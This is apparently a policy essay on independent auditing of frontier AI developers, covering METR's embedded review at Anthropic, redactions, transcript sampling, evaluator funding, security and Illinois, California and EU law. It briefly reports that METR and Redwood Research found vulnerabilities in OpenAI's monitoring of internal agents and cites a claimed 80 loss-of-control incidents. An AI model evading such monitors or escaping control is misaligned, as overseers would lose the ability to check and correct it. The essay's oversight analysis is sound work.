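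The best available example of what evaluators can learn from access concerns research speed, not alignment. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, though it said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

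Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, but it would have left a reader more confident than the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but adds that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outside tester who had access only to the finished models could not have compared the two versions of the report.

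Almost all of the evidence still came from Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received, including scores for unreleased models, computing records, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic set the scope of the interviews in advance and withheld a few items as too sensitive. Two of its researchers also spent substantial time collecting data and doing analysis for the project.

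Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that, partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Readers should be wary of the company's claims about that division until somebody completes the check. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors, like financial auditors, draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

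METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

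McCandlish's argument is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but not from every independent body. The PCAOB's inspectors can inspect a financial auditor's files even though shareholders can't see them. Nobody has the same power to inspect METR's full report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena METR's.

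It is also unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Rapid progress might attract investors, but it also strengthens the case for restricting the company, so readers can't treat the result as either an admission or a boast.

### Six people and 100,000 transcripts

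Embedded evaluators may see very little even with full access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process.

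Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week. If each of METR's six people read 50 a day, which is optimistic, they would read 1,500 in a working week, or 1.5% of those flagged. A random sample of that size would have about a 95% chance of including at least one example of a problem that affects one transcript in 500. If only ten of the 100,000 showed the problem, the chance would be about 14%.

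The team could therefore learn something useful about common problems but little about rare ones, which could include the serious one. The first calculation also works only if the evaluators draw the sample themselves. If the developer's staff or its model chooses the transcripts, the 95% figure is meaningless. METR and Redwood Research relied on a model to read most of the material in the Hugging Face investigation, and a larger team would reduce that dependence.

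A temporary visit also makes it hard to follow up. In a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Who pays the evaluator

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Developers give it access and free use of their models, as METR's *Featured Research* discloses. The free use is worth a significant amount of money, but METR could probably afford to pay for it.

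The case for letting developers pay for audits is that someone has to pay, and developers create the risk. Donations may not keep up if every large developer needs several audits a year, and a charity whose donors worry about AI might be slow to report that a model is safe. Firms that charge for audits can also hire more people, and clients can sue them for bad work. Companies pay their own financial auditors almost everywhere.

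The argument against client-paid auditors is that depending on a client's fees gives them a reason not to upset the client. Parmalat, Satyam and Wirecard all paid their auditors. But those cases don't prove that the fees caused the failures, because Wasendorf's forged letters also fooled the NFA, which Peregrine had not hired and could not dismiss.

Brundage and colleagues let the developer pay the auditor at the lower levels, but ask for disclosure and, from AAL-2, for auditors with revenue from several clients. At AAL-3 they want the money to come from another source. They also propose a body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors, and standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A developer could also pay into a common fund while somebody else chooses its auditor, which would keep the cost on the industry.

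An evaluator that takes no fees still depends on the company for access. METR acknowledged in its Anthropic report that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the research section of an earlier Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic still gave METR's staff desks five months later, so on that occasion criticism did not end METR's access.

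People also move between evaluators and developers. Bot Mutiny reports that a member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. These were sensible steps, but they depended on the person telling METR about the talks. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, and OpenAI's protocols have a section on them. Long cooling-off periods have a drawback in such a small field, because the people best able to evaluate a developer are often the ones it wants to hire.

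### The security objection

Developers have security reasons to limit access. Rivals and foreign governments would like to know how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models, and every extra person with access is another target. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

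METR also now has agreements with both companies, and its staff could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to the other. This makes Anthropic's decision to withhold its model architecture easier to understand. But according to a source quoted by Reuters, information that developers regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For instance, the architecture might affect how much of a model's reasoning people monitoring it can see.

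Companies face a similar conflict when one considers buying another. The buyer often has a "clean team" read the target's secrets and keeps that team out of commercial decisions. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI audits, along with company-issued devices, work on the developer's premises and contractual penalties for leaks. METR's six people at Anthropic already use company hardware in company offices. They probably add little risk, since many more employees have similar access.

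Security is therefore a stronger reason to withhold a detail from the public than from an embedded evaluator. If a developer withholds something even from the evaluator, the evaluator should at least be able to tell readers what type of information is missing.

### What the law adds

All of these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. A developer can choose not to sign an agreement, or decline to renew one after a report it dislikes. Legislators in Illinois, California and the European Union have each addressed part of this problem.

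Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. This legal duty would stop a developer from skipping the audit in a bad year, the way McKesson's auditors could skip letters to customers before 1939, but it would not by itself make the auditor independent. If developers choose and pay the auditors, as companies do in finance, the quality of the audits will depend on who oversees the auditors and what developers must show them.

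California's AB 1405 proposes a state registry of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. The registry would help a developer's customers find out whether an auditor exists and whether it has a bad record, but enrolling would not show that the auditor is competent.

Another Californian bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against lawsuits over harm. This protection would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. For the scheme to work, the state would have had to withdraw approval from lax certifiers, much as APAS barred EY from taking new public-interest clients after Wirecard.

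The European Commission has a stronger power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, partly by evaluating a model itself. It may do this when the provider has not supplied enough information to judge compliance, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

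Here the developer doesn't choose or pay the evaluator, and it doesn't choose the question. But the evidence still passes through the developer, because its staff provide the connection to the model. They could connect the Commission to a different version from the one customers use, and the Commission would need its own check of the model's identity to notice. The Commission also has to find experts who understand the newest models, and many of them work for developers or for evaluators that have agreements with developers.

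Lawsuits are another way to obtain a developer's records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, claims that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In an American civil case, each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other, and a judge settles disputes about what to hand over. These demands could produce internal messages that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read. But a lawsuit comes only after the harm, and the judge may keep sensitive documents sealed.
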